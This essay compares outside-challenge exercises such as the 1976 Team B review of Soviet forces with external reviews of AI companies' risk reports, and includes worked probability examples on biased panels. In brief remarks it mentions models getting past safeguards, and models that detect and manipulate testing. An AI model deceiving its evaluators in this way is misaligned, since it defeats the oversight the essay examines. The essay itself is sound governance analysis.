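# What competitive alternative analysis exercises teach about external reviews of AI risk

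## What is an alternative assessment, and what is it for?

An alternative assessment is a judgment that insiders or outsiders produce to test or rival an organisation's official one. In the best-known case, in 1976, the US government let an outside panel, Team B, challenge the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Fifty years later, AI companies have begun to let outsiders judge what the companies write about the dangers of their models.

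Alternative assessments exist because organisations often have to judge how dangerous something is before the evidence is complete. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for intelligence analysts, lists some of the obstacles: information is incomplete and ambiguous, adversaries conceal their intentions and capabilities, and the human mind has limits. Adding staff may not help, because colleagues read the same reports, learn the same methods and hear one another's opinions. If they share a mistaken assumption, their agreement can look like confirmation.

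On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint warning report that a major Arab-Israeli war was unlikely in the immediate future. The war began two days later. James Marchio (2023) describes the aftermath in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, conceded that the agencies had misread the facts more than they had lacked them. He wanted the consensus to be challenged automatically, and his staff spent more than a year designing a way to do it, but Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on the design. Staff had predicted in one memo that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but disagree over the details.

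### The kinds of review

Kinds of review differ mainly in who chooses the reviewers, what evidence the reviewers see, whether they must argue one side, and who decides after they finish.

In competitive analysis, an organiser gives the same evidence to two or more teams, which reach conclusions separately and then confront each other. The 1976 exercise was of this kind. The US Army's red-team manual, *RT Handbook v6*, describes a similar method called "Team A/Team B". Each team builds the best case it can for an assigned hypothesis, the teams debate in front of a "jury of peers", and the jury recommends further research. The policymaker then judges which argument is stronger. The manual suggests giving analysts positions they normally reject, so that they become more aware of their own habits of mind. A team with an assigned hypothesis, unlike one free to reach any conclusion, cannot report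 that the official estimate was right after all.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a view, whatever they personally believe. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century to document every possible argument against candidates for sainthood. In the Army's version, the advocate tries to prove the opposite of a stated belief, using existing evidence and a new search for evidence against it. Several officials whom Colby's staff interviewed in 1974 disliked the idea. One argued that role-players drift towards extreme positions, partly because everybody knows they are playing a role. Another asked what policymakers could do, other than worry, about a rival view that the agency had no grounds for accepting.

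"Red team" has two meanings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses the term for a team that subjects an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge". In computer security and AI development, a red team more often attacks a system: its members try to break into a network, or to write prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* covers both activities, along with simulations. Results from the two kinds of red team need to be treated differently. A successful break-in demonstrates a weakness, but a failed one shows little, because a better attacker might have succeeded. An objection to an argument has to be weighed before it shows anything. The Ministry of Defence also warns against confusing red teams with "red cells", groups that take an adversary's viewpoint and work out how it might react.

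Peer review is the scientific community's routine check on quality. OMB, the US president's budget office, set rules for it across the federal agencies (OMB 2005). An agency helps choose the reviewers and the questions they answer, called the "charge", which it sends them with a draft report. OMB requires agencies to address reviewers' conflicts of interest, such as ties to regulated businesses, and their independence from the agency.

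An audit is narrower, because the auditor only compares what an organisation did with a fixed standard, often the organisation's own rules. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, sets out how it manages catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy includes something close to an audit, in which an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even if its estimate of risk were badly mistaken.

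In an external review, an outside body assesses the substance of a risk report, which is an AI company's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why. The outside body then publishes its judgment of the report's evidence, reasoning and conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers read a nearly complete private version of the report and state where they disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and calls its own practice an experiment.

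The table gives typical answers to the four questions. Individual cases vary, sometimes a good deal.

| Kind of review | Who chooses the reviewers? | What do they see? | Must they argue one side? | Who decides afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive analysis | The organisation or its overseers | The same evidence as the official team | Only if the organiser assigns hypotheses | The policymaker who reads both cases |
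| Devil's advocate | The organisation | Whatever the authors saw, plus anything new | Yes | The authors' superiors |
| Red team (arguments) | The organisation | The plan and the case for it | No, though they look for faults | Whoever owns the plan |
| Red team (systems) | The system's owner | The system, sometimes with its internals | No, but they must try to break it | The system's owner |
| Peer review | An agency or a journal | A draft, often without the raw data | No | The agency or the editor |
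| Audit | The organisation or a regulator | Records of what the organisation did | No | The organisation or the regulator |
| External review | The AI company, with approval from a separate trust | A nearly complete risk report | No | The company's chief executive and its safety officer |

The organisation under review, or someone close to it, makes most of the choices and decisions. Outsiders bring problems too. Richard Shryock, who led the agencies' inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the ideal challenger would have no preconceptions, or "at least not the same ones as the pros". An outsider may be free of the organisation's error but bring a different one, and if the organisers pick several outsiders who think alike, the panel can develop its own consensus.

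### What a review can improve

People who commission reviews tend to say they want a better judgment, which can mean several things. They may want a more accurate estimate. They may want better reasoning, in which analysts state their assumptions, consider other explanations and draw only conclusions that the evidence supports. Or they may want whoever has to act on the estimate to understand how far off it could be.

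A decision maker can misjudge the uncertainty in a sound estimate. The CIA's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* gives the example of the word "unlikely". To an analyst, it usually means odds of about three to one against, which is reason enough to move on to the next question. A policymaker with an agenda to advance may see the same odds as a one-in-four chance well worth pursuing. A review that replaced the word with a number would have helped such a reader without changing the estimate.

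The three improvements do not always occur together, as an invented example shows. A water authority wants to know the chance that a dam will fail in the next fifty years. Its engineers put the chance of an extreme flood in that period at 10% and the chance that the dam gives way in such a flood at 40%, and multiply the two to get 4%. Suppose both inputs should be 20%. The errors cancel, so the true risk is also 4%. An outside panel goes through the rainfall records, correctly raises the flood figure to 20% and leaves the other at 40%, which gives an estimate of 8%. The panel's reasoning is better than the engineers' because it has removed one of the two errors, but its estimate is twice the true risk.

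How certain the minister feels depends on how the panel reports its estimate. If the panel reports only "8%", the minister will probably feel surer than before but be further from the truth. If it adds that the 40% figure rests on one old test, and that anything from 10% to 50% would fit the evidence, the minister has a range of 2% to 10%. That range contains the true figure, even though the panel's best guess is still worse than the engineers'.

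In a real case, nobody knows the true figure. Whether the dam stands or fails, the outcome would not settle whether 4% or 8% had been the better estimate. Organisations therefore tend to grade the reasoning, which they can see. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, found that U.S. intelligence agencies regularly evaluated samples of their finished reports for quality but did not try to assess whether the reports were accurate. In a small pilot, Artner and colleagues compared reports that used structured techniques, a family of methods that includes devil's advocacy, with reports that did not. Those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes, which is an improvement in reasoning but does not show whether the forecasts were any better. The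 study also cites academic studies in which a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

Advocates of challenge have not always promised accuracy either. In 1982 a panel of senior reviewers told the head of the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the agencies' joint estimates, how devil's advocacy might help. By Marchio's account, the panel said it could bring closer scrutiny of evidence, make analysts more alert to other hypotheses, and make readers more aware of the range of probabilities, but did not list more accurate estimates among the benefits.

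### Estimating Soviet forces and estimating AI risk

Judging the danger from a language model is more like judging the danger from a missile force than one might expect, even though the two have little in common.

In both cases, the people making the judgment lack some of the most important evidence. The Soviet government hid its weapons programmes, and its intentions were even harder to observe. An AI company can observe its own model's behaviour but has to infer what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. Outsiders know even less, because the company may withhold technical details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

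In both subjects, some people also have a stake in the answer. Estimates of Soviet strength affected defence budgets and arms control, and an estimate of AI risk can affect whether a company may sell its product. These people can distort a judgment without lying, by changing the standard of proof. The CIA paper describes an analyst who reported that a development damaging to an administration's policy was almost certainly taking place. A critic replied that the analyst "couldn't get a murder-one conviction" on that evidence. A criminal court's standard makes little sense for a warning, but demanding it gives people a way to dismiss warnings they don't like.

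The outcomes that matter most are also rare or still in the future. There was no record of past nuclear wars between superpowers from which to calculate a rate, and there is none of AI systems sabotaging their makers. When a mistake could be disastrous, people reasonably ask for a worst-case estimate, a judgment of the most that could happen. One former official told Colby's staff that analysts should commit to a firm best judgment, and add a worst-case analysis where being wrong would have very serious consequences. The advice is sensible as long as readers can tell the two apart. A critic who compares a worst case with an official best guess will seem to have found an underestimate, when the two sides may only have answered different questions.

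AI evaluators can test the system they are assessing, which gives them one large advantage over Cold War analysts. American analysts could not order a Soviet missile launch to measure the missile's accuracy, but an evaluator can run a model thousands of times, vary the conditions and let someone else repeat the experiment. It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". To the extent that they can, evaluators face the problem of deception, which intelligence officers know well. Analysts following the Army's manual ask whether a foreign actor has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive them, and similar questions now apply to a model under test.

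The other difference makes the AI reviewer's job harder. In 1976 the CIA and its challengers were both studying another country's missiles. The agency had a reputation to defend, but the government could hand its files to a rival team. An AI company holds the evidence about itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The company also writes the official estimate and, under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and safety officer normally decide whether that estimate is adequate and whether to release the model. In the Soviet case, a foreign government held the evidence, an intelligence service wrote the estimate, and a president made the decisions. An outside reviewer of AI risk has to get evidence from the company whose judgment is under review,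 and then persuade that company to act on the findings.

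## How was Team B set up, and did the choice of members fix its conclusion?

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Foreign Policy* that American officials had spent years predicting fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. Many people then believed that Washington habitually exaggerated the threat and so kept an arms race going. The government's secret forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the US intelligence agencies' joint judgments, which also record dissents. Each year the agencies rewrote the NIE on Soviet forces for a nuclear war with the United States.

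The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1974), a group of prominent outsiders who advised the White House on the quality of intelligence, shared Wohlstetter's suspicion. In June 1974 it told the president that it had, that spring, disputed a statement in the latest estimate. A year later the board asked for a rival team.

### The board's complaint and Colby's answer

On 8 August 1975 the board met President Ford at the White House, and its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed him a letter. In *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)* (1975), Anderson called the 1974 estimate "seriously misleading" and complained that it projected complacency. The agencies had judged it extremely unlikely that, at any time in the next ten years, Soviet leaders would think they could launch an attack that prevented devastating American retaliation.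 Anderson thought the evidence was too thin for such confidence about how accurately Soviet missiles could hit American missile silos, whether American submarines would stay hidden, and whether American bombers could get through Soviet air defences. He wrote that analysts had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy when the data could support either.

Anderson's first proposal was to have separate teams analyse the most critical questions in competition. He also suggested that, where data were thin, decision makers should ask the agencies for two briefs, one making the best case that the country faced a serious problem and the other making the best case that it did not. The organisers of the 1976 exercise adopted the competition but not the two briefs.

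Colby, still director of central intelligence, set out his objections in a November letter to Ford. The heads of the agencies had endorsed the letter unanimously, and his deputy George Carver (1975) circulated it to them in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*. Colby doubted that an improvised group could produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community, which already consulted outside experts. He accepted that such a group could draw up sharp scenarios of what the Soviets might do, but argued that analysts also had to judge how likely each unpleasant possibility was and say which weapons the Soviets would probably not have. He asked the board to read the 1975 estimate, which was almost ready, before anyone changed the procedure.

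The board met the estimators on 4 December. Howard Stoertz, who managed the estimate, had prepared a briefing but never got to finish it. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, the physicist Edward Teller objected that three sentences on the strategic balance failed to convey "the proper sense of anxiety". John Foster, a former head of Pentagon research, wanted to see the worst and best cases that the data would support. Carver answered that analysts could not give a policymaker only the two extremes.

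Part of the dispute was technical. The physicist Albert Latter had estimated the accuracy of the Soviet SS-9 missile using a method that the agencies' analysts had examined and rejected. Teller thought it improper to set the result aside, because the difference in accuracy mattered as much in an attack on silos as an eightfold increase in warhead power. Stoertz admitted that the agencies could almost certainly never refute Latter with the remote sensors they had. Two competent groups could evidently read the same evidence differently, which is a fair reason to want a second opinion.

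The board was less united than its letter to Ford suggests. Leo Cherne, who became chairman the next year, told Teller that no one could read the 1975 estimate and come away with a tranquil view of the Soviet threat, although he agreed that policymakers needed best and worst cases. Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola, thought the estimate was much better than the previous one and privately called it an excellent job. Galvin, Teller and Foster still went on to find weaknesses in it, and the board proposed competitive analysis again in April 1976.

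By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and he agreed. It was an election year, and according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the collected documents, Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination by charging that the country had fallen behind while the administration concentrated on détente, the easing of tension with Moscow.

### The rules

Carver met Galvin in Chicago in May to settle how the experiment would work, then drafted the letter of agreement himself. Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on the covering note. The CIA had therefore largely written the twelve ground rules that Cherne, the board's new chairman, proposed under his own name in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)*.

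Under these rules the agencies would prepare the 1976 estimate as usual, and their analysts became the "A Team". Bush would choose three issues after consulting the national security adviser, then pick a B Team for each in consultation with the board's committee on estimates. B Team members had to have expert knowledge and security clearances, and could not be working on the estimate. Each B Team would see everything the government knew about its subject, work separately from the A Team and finish its draft when the A Team did.

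The two sides would then exchange drafts and meet. The meetings were meant to make each side defend its use of evidence before people who knew the technical details equally well, and Cherne insisted that they not aim at compromise or consensus. Afterwards both sides could revise, and each would comment in writing on the other's text. The agency heads would discuss the whole package. Bush would issue the official estimate, and selected readers would get the B Teams' reports in a separate volume, along with both sides' comments. Finally, a panel of senior officials would review the experiment.

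This careful design protected the B Teams from pressure to agree with the official view, but Cherne's rules did not address the range of opinion within a team. They would have allowed a panel whose members disagreed with one another or one whose members all thought the agencies complacent.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), a summary of a longer classified study, is the main public account of how the organisers applied the rules. The committee found that members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the three panels. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied defences against low-flying bombers, both subjects of Anderson's complaint. His third subject, the safety of American submarines, had no panel of its own. The remaining panel studied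 Soviet strategic objectives, meaning what the Soviet leaders wanted their forces for. This panel is usually called Team B, and from here on the name refers only to it.

### Choosing Team B

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Graham had recently run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The team's five advisers included Paul Nitze, who had held senior posts in defence and arms control since the 1940s, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

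The organisers picked Team B's members for their views, and the members said so in the opening pages of their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). They described themselves as "deliberately selected" from experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They added that they had tried hard to look at the evidence objectively. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), a sympathetic reprint of excerpts, keeps the sentence about objectivity but replaces the one about selection with an ellipsis.

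The question Team B was given favoured the view its members leaned toward. By Team B's own account, its job was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the NIEs concluded. If so, it was to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. Nobody asked for the best case that Soviet objectives were less ambitious. A good case can be made for a false claim, so a "yes" would not have shown that the official view was mistaken.

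The members seem to have understood their role in those terms. At their first meeting, on 18 August, they agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes at the start of the CIA file *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Pipes said that the board had given the team no fixed mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. The same day, before hearing any outside briefings, the members agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive.

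The minutes also contain some evidence that the conclusion was not fixed in advance. A week later Pipes described the first task conditionally: the team would reinterpret the data to see whether a different estimate was possible and, if it was, argue for it as strongly as they could. Members also disagreed on matters of substance. Graham thought the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. When Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets might be hiding one missile capability because concealment was part of their philosophy, Jasper Welch, an air force general on the advisory panel, answered that they had little to gain by hiding it in this case. However, these disagreements were among people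 who already agreed that the official estimate was too mild.

### Team B's case

Team B had twelve weeks, and some members had less. It acknowledged that this was too short and that its report had flaws as a result. The report mainly criticizes how the agencies reasoned and presents a rival account of what Soviet leaders wanted.

Team B first criticised the agencies' use of sources. Satellites and listening posts supplied plenty of "hard" data about Soviet weapons but little about their purpose. The evidence about purpose was "soft": speeches, military writings, history and the workings of the Soviet system. Team B argued that analysts neglected this evidence, even though nobody can interpret a missile programme without some idea of what it is for. It said they filled the gap with American assumptions, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". In Team B's account, because Americans regarded nuclear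 war as mutual suicide, the NIEs assumed that Soviet leaders did too, and that once the Soviet Union could deter an attack it would want to slow the arms race and spend more on consumers.

Team B traced the results through old estimates. In 1964 the agencies had seen no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of long-range missiles. By 1967 and 1968 they conceded that it might be aiming at parity. They did not treat superiority as a serious possibility until 1974 and 1975. Team B further explained the pattern by arguing that analysts knew a grim estimate could complicate arms control talks. Some members also felt that civilian agencies toned down the pessimism of military ones. Team B added that analysts studied each weapon in isolation, so they could dismiss every programme as minor and miss their combined significance.

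Team B wrote that Soviet leaders sought global hegemony and strategic superiority, believed that a nuclear war could be fought and won, and treated détente and arms control as ways of competing with the United States. The panel warned of a possible "short term threat cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983", which it thought the agencies had not examined carefully enough.

Ten shorter papers dealt with particular forces. Team B argued, for example, that the Backfire bomber could reach the United States, and that the Soviets could quickly turn the SS-20, a medium-range mobile missile, into an intercontinental one by adding a third stage. It also argued that Soviet civil defence was part of a plan to survive a nuclear war.

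Some of Team B's arguments required much stronger evidence for reassurance than for alarm. On missile defence, its main point was that the evidence did not support an "indisputable conclusion" that the Soviets had lost interest or cut back. Little in intelligence is indisputable, so an analyst held to that standard could hardly ever report that a danger had receded.

Team B's treatment of Soviet caution shows a related difficulty. The team accepted that Moscow had been careful, and had backed out of confrontations with the United States even when this was humiliating. It attributed this caution to military weakness and expected it to fade as Soviet strength grew. That may have been a reasonable theory, and later events could test its prediction. In 1976, however, it meant that past caution could not count as evidence against the view that Soviet aims were aggressive.

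### Confrontations and leaks

The teams had only occasional contact while drafting, then confronted one another formally three times. The Senate committee reported real give and take in the sessions on missile accuracy and air defence, and thought those two panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. It reported that the discussion of Soviet objectives was less conclusive, with little give and take about the broader issues.

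The technical panels were not obviously friendlier to the official view. According to the CIA minutes, when the three panels compared notes on 9 September, Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel said that his group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the NIE estimated, though he acknowledged that there were no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. James Drake of the air defence panel thought that Soviet defences could cut an attacking bomber force to perhaps 10 or 15% of its original size. He and his colleague Charles Lerch also said that they had too much data to evaluate in the time available. All three panels, then, leaned towards seeing a greater threat. But two groups of specialists who disagree about guidance instruments or radar posts can correct each other on specific details, while it is much harder to correct someone's view of what the Soviet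 leadership ultimately wanted.

The agencies made their own position worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate what the committee called "prestigious and articulate" B Team authorities. Cherne had written his rules on the assumption that the debaters would be peers, equally versed in the technical details, and the analysts probably did know the details as well as their opponents. But a former general or ambassador has other advantages in a debate, and an observer may be able to tell who argued better but not who was right.

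On 2 December Team B discussed what to do with its report. Pipes wanted as large an audience as possible, but a CIA official had refused to declassify the text. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the whole effort. Leaks followed, although Bush and Cherne had both expressly forbidden them. On 26 December the *New York Times* published the claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". By then Ford had lost the election. Jimmy Carter took office in January and soon abolished the advisory board.

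The Senate committee flatly denied the claim of a 180-degree turn. It did not publish its evidence, but earlier estimates support the denial because they show that the agencies' view was already shifting. In 1974, the Office of the Historian notes, the agencies judged that the Soviets probably sought at least equality and, if possible, "some degree of strategic advantage". The 1975 estimate, in a passage that Team B itself quoted, raised the question of whether Soviet leaders sought some form of superiority. The 1976 estimate therefore could not have been a complete reversal. Pressure could still have moved it some distance, and the committee's denial does not settle how far.

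### The Senate committee and its critics

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. It declined to judge whose estimates of the Soviet Union were correct and confined itself to procedure. It concluded that outside experts had a legitimate role in reviewing NIEs and that past estimates would have benefited from such review. It found that Team B had made some valid criticisms, but that its members represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and that the organisers had composed the panel in a way that made the outcome "predetermined". Team B had also spent much of its effort on estimates from earlier years, although the board and Bush had agreed that it should produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

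The committee also criticized the agencies, whose official estimate had a discussion of Soviet objectives that it thought "too brief to be useful". This was close to Team B's own complaint. The committee rejected the description of the dispute as hawks against doves, because the agencies' analysts held a wide range of views. It recommended that outside reviews continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision.

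Three senators added statements. Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, went further than the committee and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He argued that the board had thought the estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. He added that the agencies already had a way to express dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought a worst-case analysis had real value, but that the director's estimate should give a best judgment of what was likely, not influenced by any wish to justify or prevent new weapons.

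The record of the December 1975 meeting partly supports Hart, whose description fits some members of the board better than others. One adviser asked for more anxiety in the text, which is a comment on its conclusion. But Foster asked for the best case as well as the worst, and two other members praised the estimate. Anderson had also written a letter proposing briefs on both sides.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, defended the choice of members. He thought the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled the country about the Soviet buildup, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators. He suggested that the right panel for such an experiment in 1962 would have been analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles a few years before. A committee tends to seek consensus, and a challenger forces it to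 face the weak points in arguments it has grown comfortable with. Moynihan added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel biased. He proposed judging arguments by how well they had predicted and explained recent events, and he thought the NIEs had largely failed by that standard.

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, attacked the committee's decision to stick to procedure. He wrote that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so it is "logically impossible" to compare the quality of two arguments without asking which was true. He thought the committee had made judgments of substance anyway, while claiming to avoid them. He also wrote that the NIEs' descriptions of the Soviet programme had seemed out of touch with reality for ten years, and that until recently the agencies had confined dissenters to footnotes. The point about footnotes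 was a direct answer to Hart, who had relied on the right to dissent. Wallop also took offence at the word "predetermined", which he read as a suggestion that distinguished scholars had written dishonest analysis.

### Learning from a predictable panel

Wallop was right that nobody can tell whether an estimate is accurate without looking at the facts. But readers can judge how much weight to give a panel's verdict before anyone knows whether it is true. That weight should depend on how likely the panel was to reach the same verdict even if it were false.

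Suppose, for example, that a president thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet threat is worse than the official estimate, and he appoints a panel of well-known hawks. If the threat is worse, they will sound the alarm with probability 0.95. If it is not, they will sound it with probability 0.90, because they read ambiguous evidence in the light of what they already believe. Imagine 1,000 presidents in this position. The threat is worse for 300 of them, and 285 of those hear an alarm. It is not worse for the other 700, but 630 of those hear an alarm too. Of the 915 presidents who hear an alarm, 285 face a worse threat, which is about 31%. The panel's alarm therefore raises the president's estimate by only about one percentage point.

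Suppose instead that he appoints a panel of mixed views, which would sound the alarm with probability 0.80 if the threat is worse and 0.30 if it is not. The alarm would sound in 240 of the 300 cases where the threat is worse and in 210 of the 700 where it is not. After an alarm, the chance that the threat is worse is therefore 240 out of 450, or about 53%.

| Invented panel | Chance of alarm if the threat is worse | Chance of alarm if it is not | President's belief after an alarm | President's belief after no alarm |
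|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% | 18% |
| Mixed views | 0.80 | 0.30 | 53% | 11% |

The mixed panel is a little less likely than the hawks to catch a real danger, but its alarm is stronger evidence because it raises fewer false alarms. The hawks' report would change the president's view substantially only if they said that the official estimate was about right. His probability should then fall from 30% to 18%, but they would say this less than one time in ten.

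Nobody in the example is dishonest, and the hawks may believe what they write, so calling the outcome "predetermined" need not imply the accusation that offended Wallop. He might still object that Team B's members held sombre views because they had read the evidence correctly for years. They may have, and in that case their opinions were worth having, but the president already knew them when he appointed the panel, so hearing them again at the end would add little.

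Nobody can assign real numbers to Team B, but the selection of its members, the one-sided question and the agreement at the first meeting suggest that it would very probably have sounded an alarm whether or not the threat was greater. In that respect it resembled the hawks in the example more than the mixed panel. The choice of members was only part of the reason, because even a balanced panel would often have said yes if asked whether a good case could be made for a greater threat.

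The greater danger is that a reader does not know how the organisers chose the panel. Someone who mistakes the hawks for the mixed panel will raise their estimate from 30% to 53% on evidence that justifies 31%. Newspaper readers who were told that outside experts had examined the secret files and reversed the government's view could easily have made that mistake.

Moynihan's answer to part of this is that a panel of people who share the official view is just as predictable, in the other direction. Suppose such a panel had a 10% chance of raising the alarm if the threat was worse and a 5% chance if it was not. Its reassurance would lower the president's estimate of the chance that the threat was worse only from 30% to 29%. Agreement among the agencies' own analysts may have been no stronger as evidence.

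His better reply is that a panel delivers arguments as well as a verdict, and readers can check an argument whatever they think of the people who made it. Suppose the hawks find a Soviet document that would turn up with probability 0.6 if the threat is worse and 0.2 if it is not, and the president's staff confirm that it is genuine. The president's probability that the threat is worse should then rise from 30% to 56%, even though the panel's verdict was almost no evidence. Strong motives can even help, since people who want to find such a document will search harder for it, but they will also leave out documents that point the other way. The remedy is an opponent with access to the same files, which Cherne's rules provided. This works less well if the opponent is a junior analyst facing a general.

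In February 1977, after Team B had reported, members of the intelligence director's staff compared its criticisms with the agencies' estimates since 1960. Their draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), described Team B's account of Soviet aims as "asserted, not documented". The staff thought the charge of consistent underestimation was far too simple, and they found no good evidence that politics had shaped the estimates. But they upheld much of the charge of mirror-imaging. Analysts had assumed that the Soviets held an American doctrine, and so expected them to settle for rough parity. According to the staff, proper study of Soviet material available at the time would have shown that Moscow had dropped that doctrine in the mid-1960s. Team B had also complained that the estimates compared American and Soviet strength without doing the analysis. The staff checked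 several recent estimates and found reasonable support for only about half of these comparisons.

The staff could reach these conclusions by reading the old estimates themselves, without having to trust Pipes and his colleagues. Some of Team B's recommendations could also stand on their own merits. It proposed that every major estimate carry an annex, written by analysts who were not responsible for the estimates under review, on the agencies' record on the subject over the previous two to ten years. It also wanted a different team of outsiders to play the adversary about every two years. The Senate committee hoped to balance each panel, whereas changing the members would vary the bias from panel to panel, provided that the organisers did not keep choosing people with the same outlook.

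Only readers with security clearances could weigh the arguments this way. The public learned the conclusion from the leaks, and Moynihan observed that the central part of the report had never appeared in the press.

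## How accurate were Team B and the official estimates?

When the Senate committee reported in 1978, nobody had a good way to find out whose estimates were true. Since then, American analysts have counted the weapons they once argued about, former Soviet officers have given interviews, and researchers have read some Soviet records. Researchers can now score Team B and the agencies by the same rule, comparing what each expected with what the Soviet Union built or did. The direction of each error matters as well as its size, because Team B's main charge was that the agencies consistently guessed too low.

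### The official record before 1976

The agencies' most famous error about missiles was a large overestimate. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, they estimated that the Soviets could have up to 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961. The historian Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the actual number in 1961 at four.

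Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, trace this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, misleading Soviet announcements and the Soviets' real success in testing missiles. Garthoff adds that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought it prudent. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence.

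A long pause in Soviet ICBM testing during 1958 and 1959 might have corrected them sooner. Analysts at the CIA, the army and the navy suspected that the missile had problems. Air Force intelligence took the pause to mean that the Soviets had solved any problems and were already deploying the missile. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of the first missiles and were waiting for a better one.

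The agencies then made the opposite mistake for most of a decade. The table uses Garthoff's figures.

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
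| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

By this time analysts could count existing launchers accurately, and their forecasts for the next year or two were usually close. Their forecasts for later years, which depended on assumptions about why the Soviets wanted missiles, were wrong. Analysts assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and that several hundred ICBMs would provide one. Even Air Force intelligence, usually the most pessimistic agency, expected no more than 900 launchers by mid-1970.

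Wohlstetter and Team B were therefore right about the 1960s. Team B's explanation, that analysts had filled a gap in the evidence with American ideas, also holds up fairly well. American doctrine held that a limited force was enough to deter an attack, but the United States had built 1,000 ICBMs in addition to a large submarine force. Analysts would have made a better forecast if they had expected the Soviets to copy what the United States built rather than follow its doctrine.

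However, the record does not support the charge of consistent underestimation. The agencies' estimates were much too high until 1961 and much too low from 1963 to about 1969. Garthoff, drawing on a 1989 CIA review, reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The agencies had therefore already begun to overestimate when Team B complained of underestimates in 1976. Of 17 new or improved weapons, analysts overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated it for one. For example, they expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it appeared in 1988.

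### Team B's claims

Garthoff concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the Soviet threat look larger. He was not a neutral judge, because in the 1970s he had published a critique of Team B's way of reading Soviet intentions. But most of the claims below are specific enough for readers to check.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | The agencies' view | Outcome |
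|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, with the ability to reach the United States | CIA: mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | 235, which the Soviets used for Europe and Asia |
| Missile accuracy | Better than the agencies thought | Half of warheads land within 470 m | Half landed within 650–700 m |
| Defence against missiles | Air-defence missiles and mobile equipment could add up to a significant shield | Air-defence missiles "not suitable" | No mobile system entered service |
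| Submarine detection | Some new systems possibly in use already | Little chance of success in ten years | The threat did not arise |
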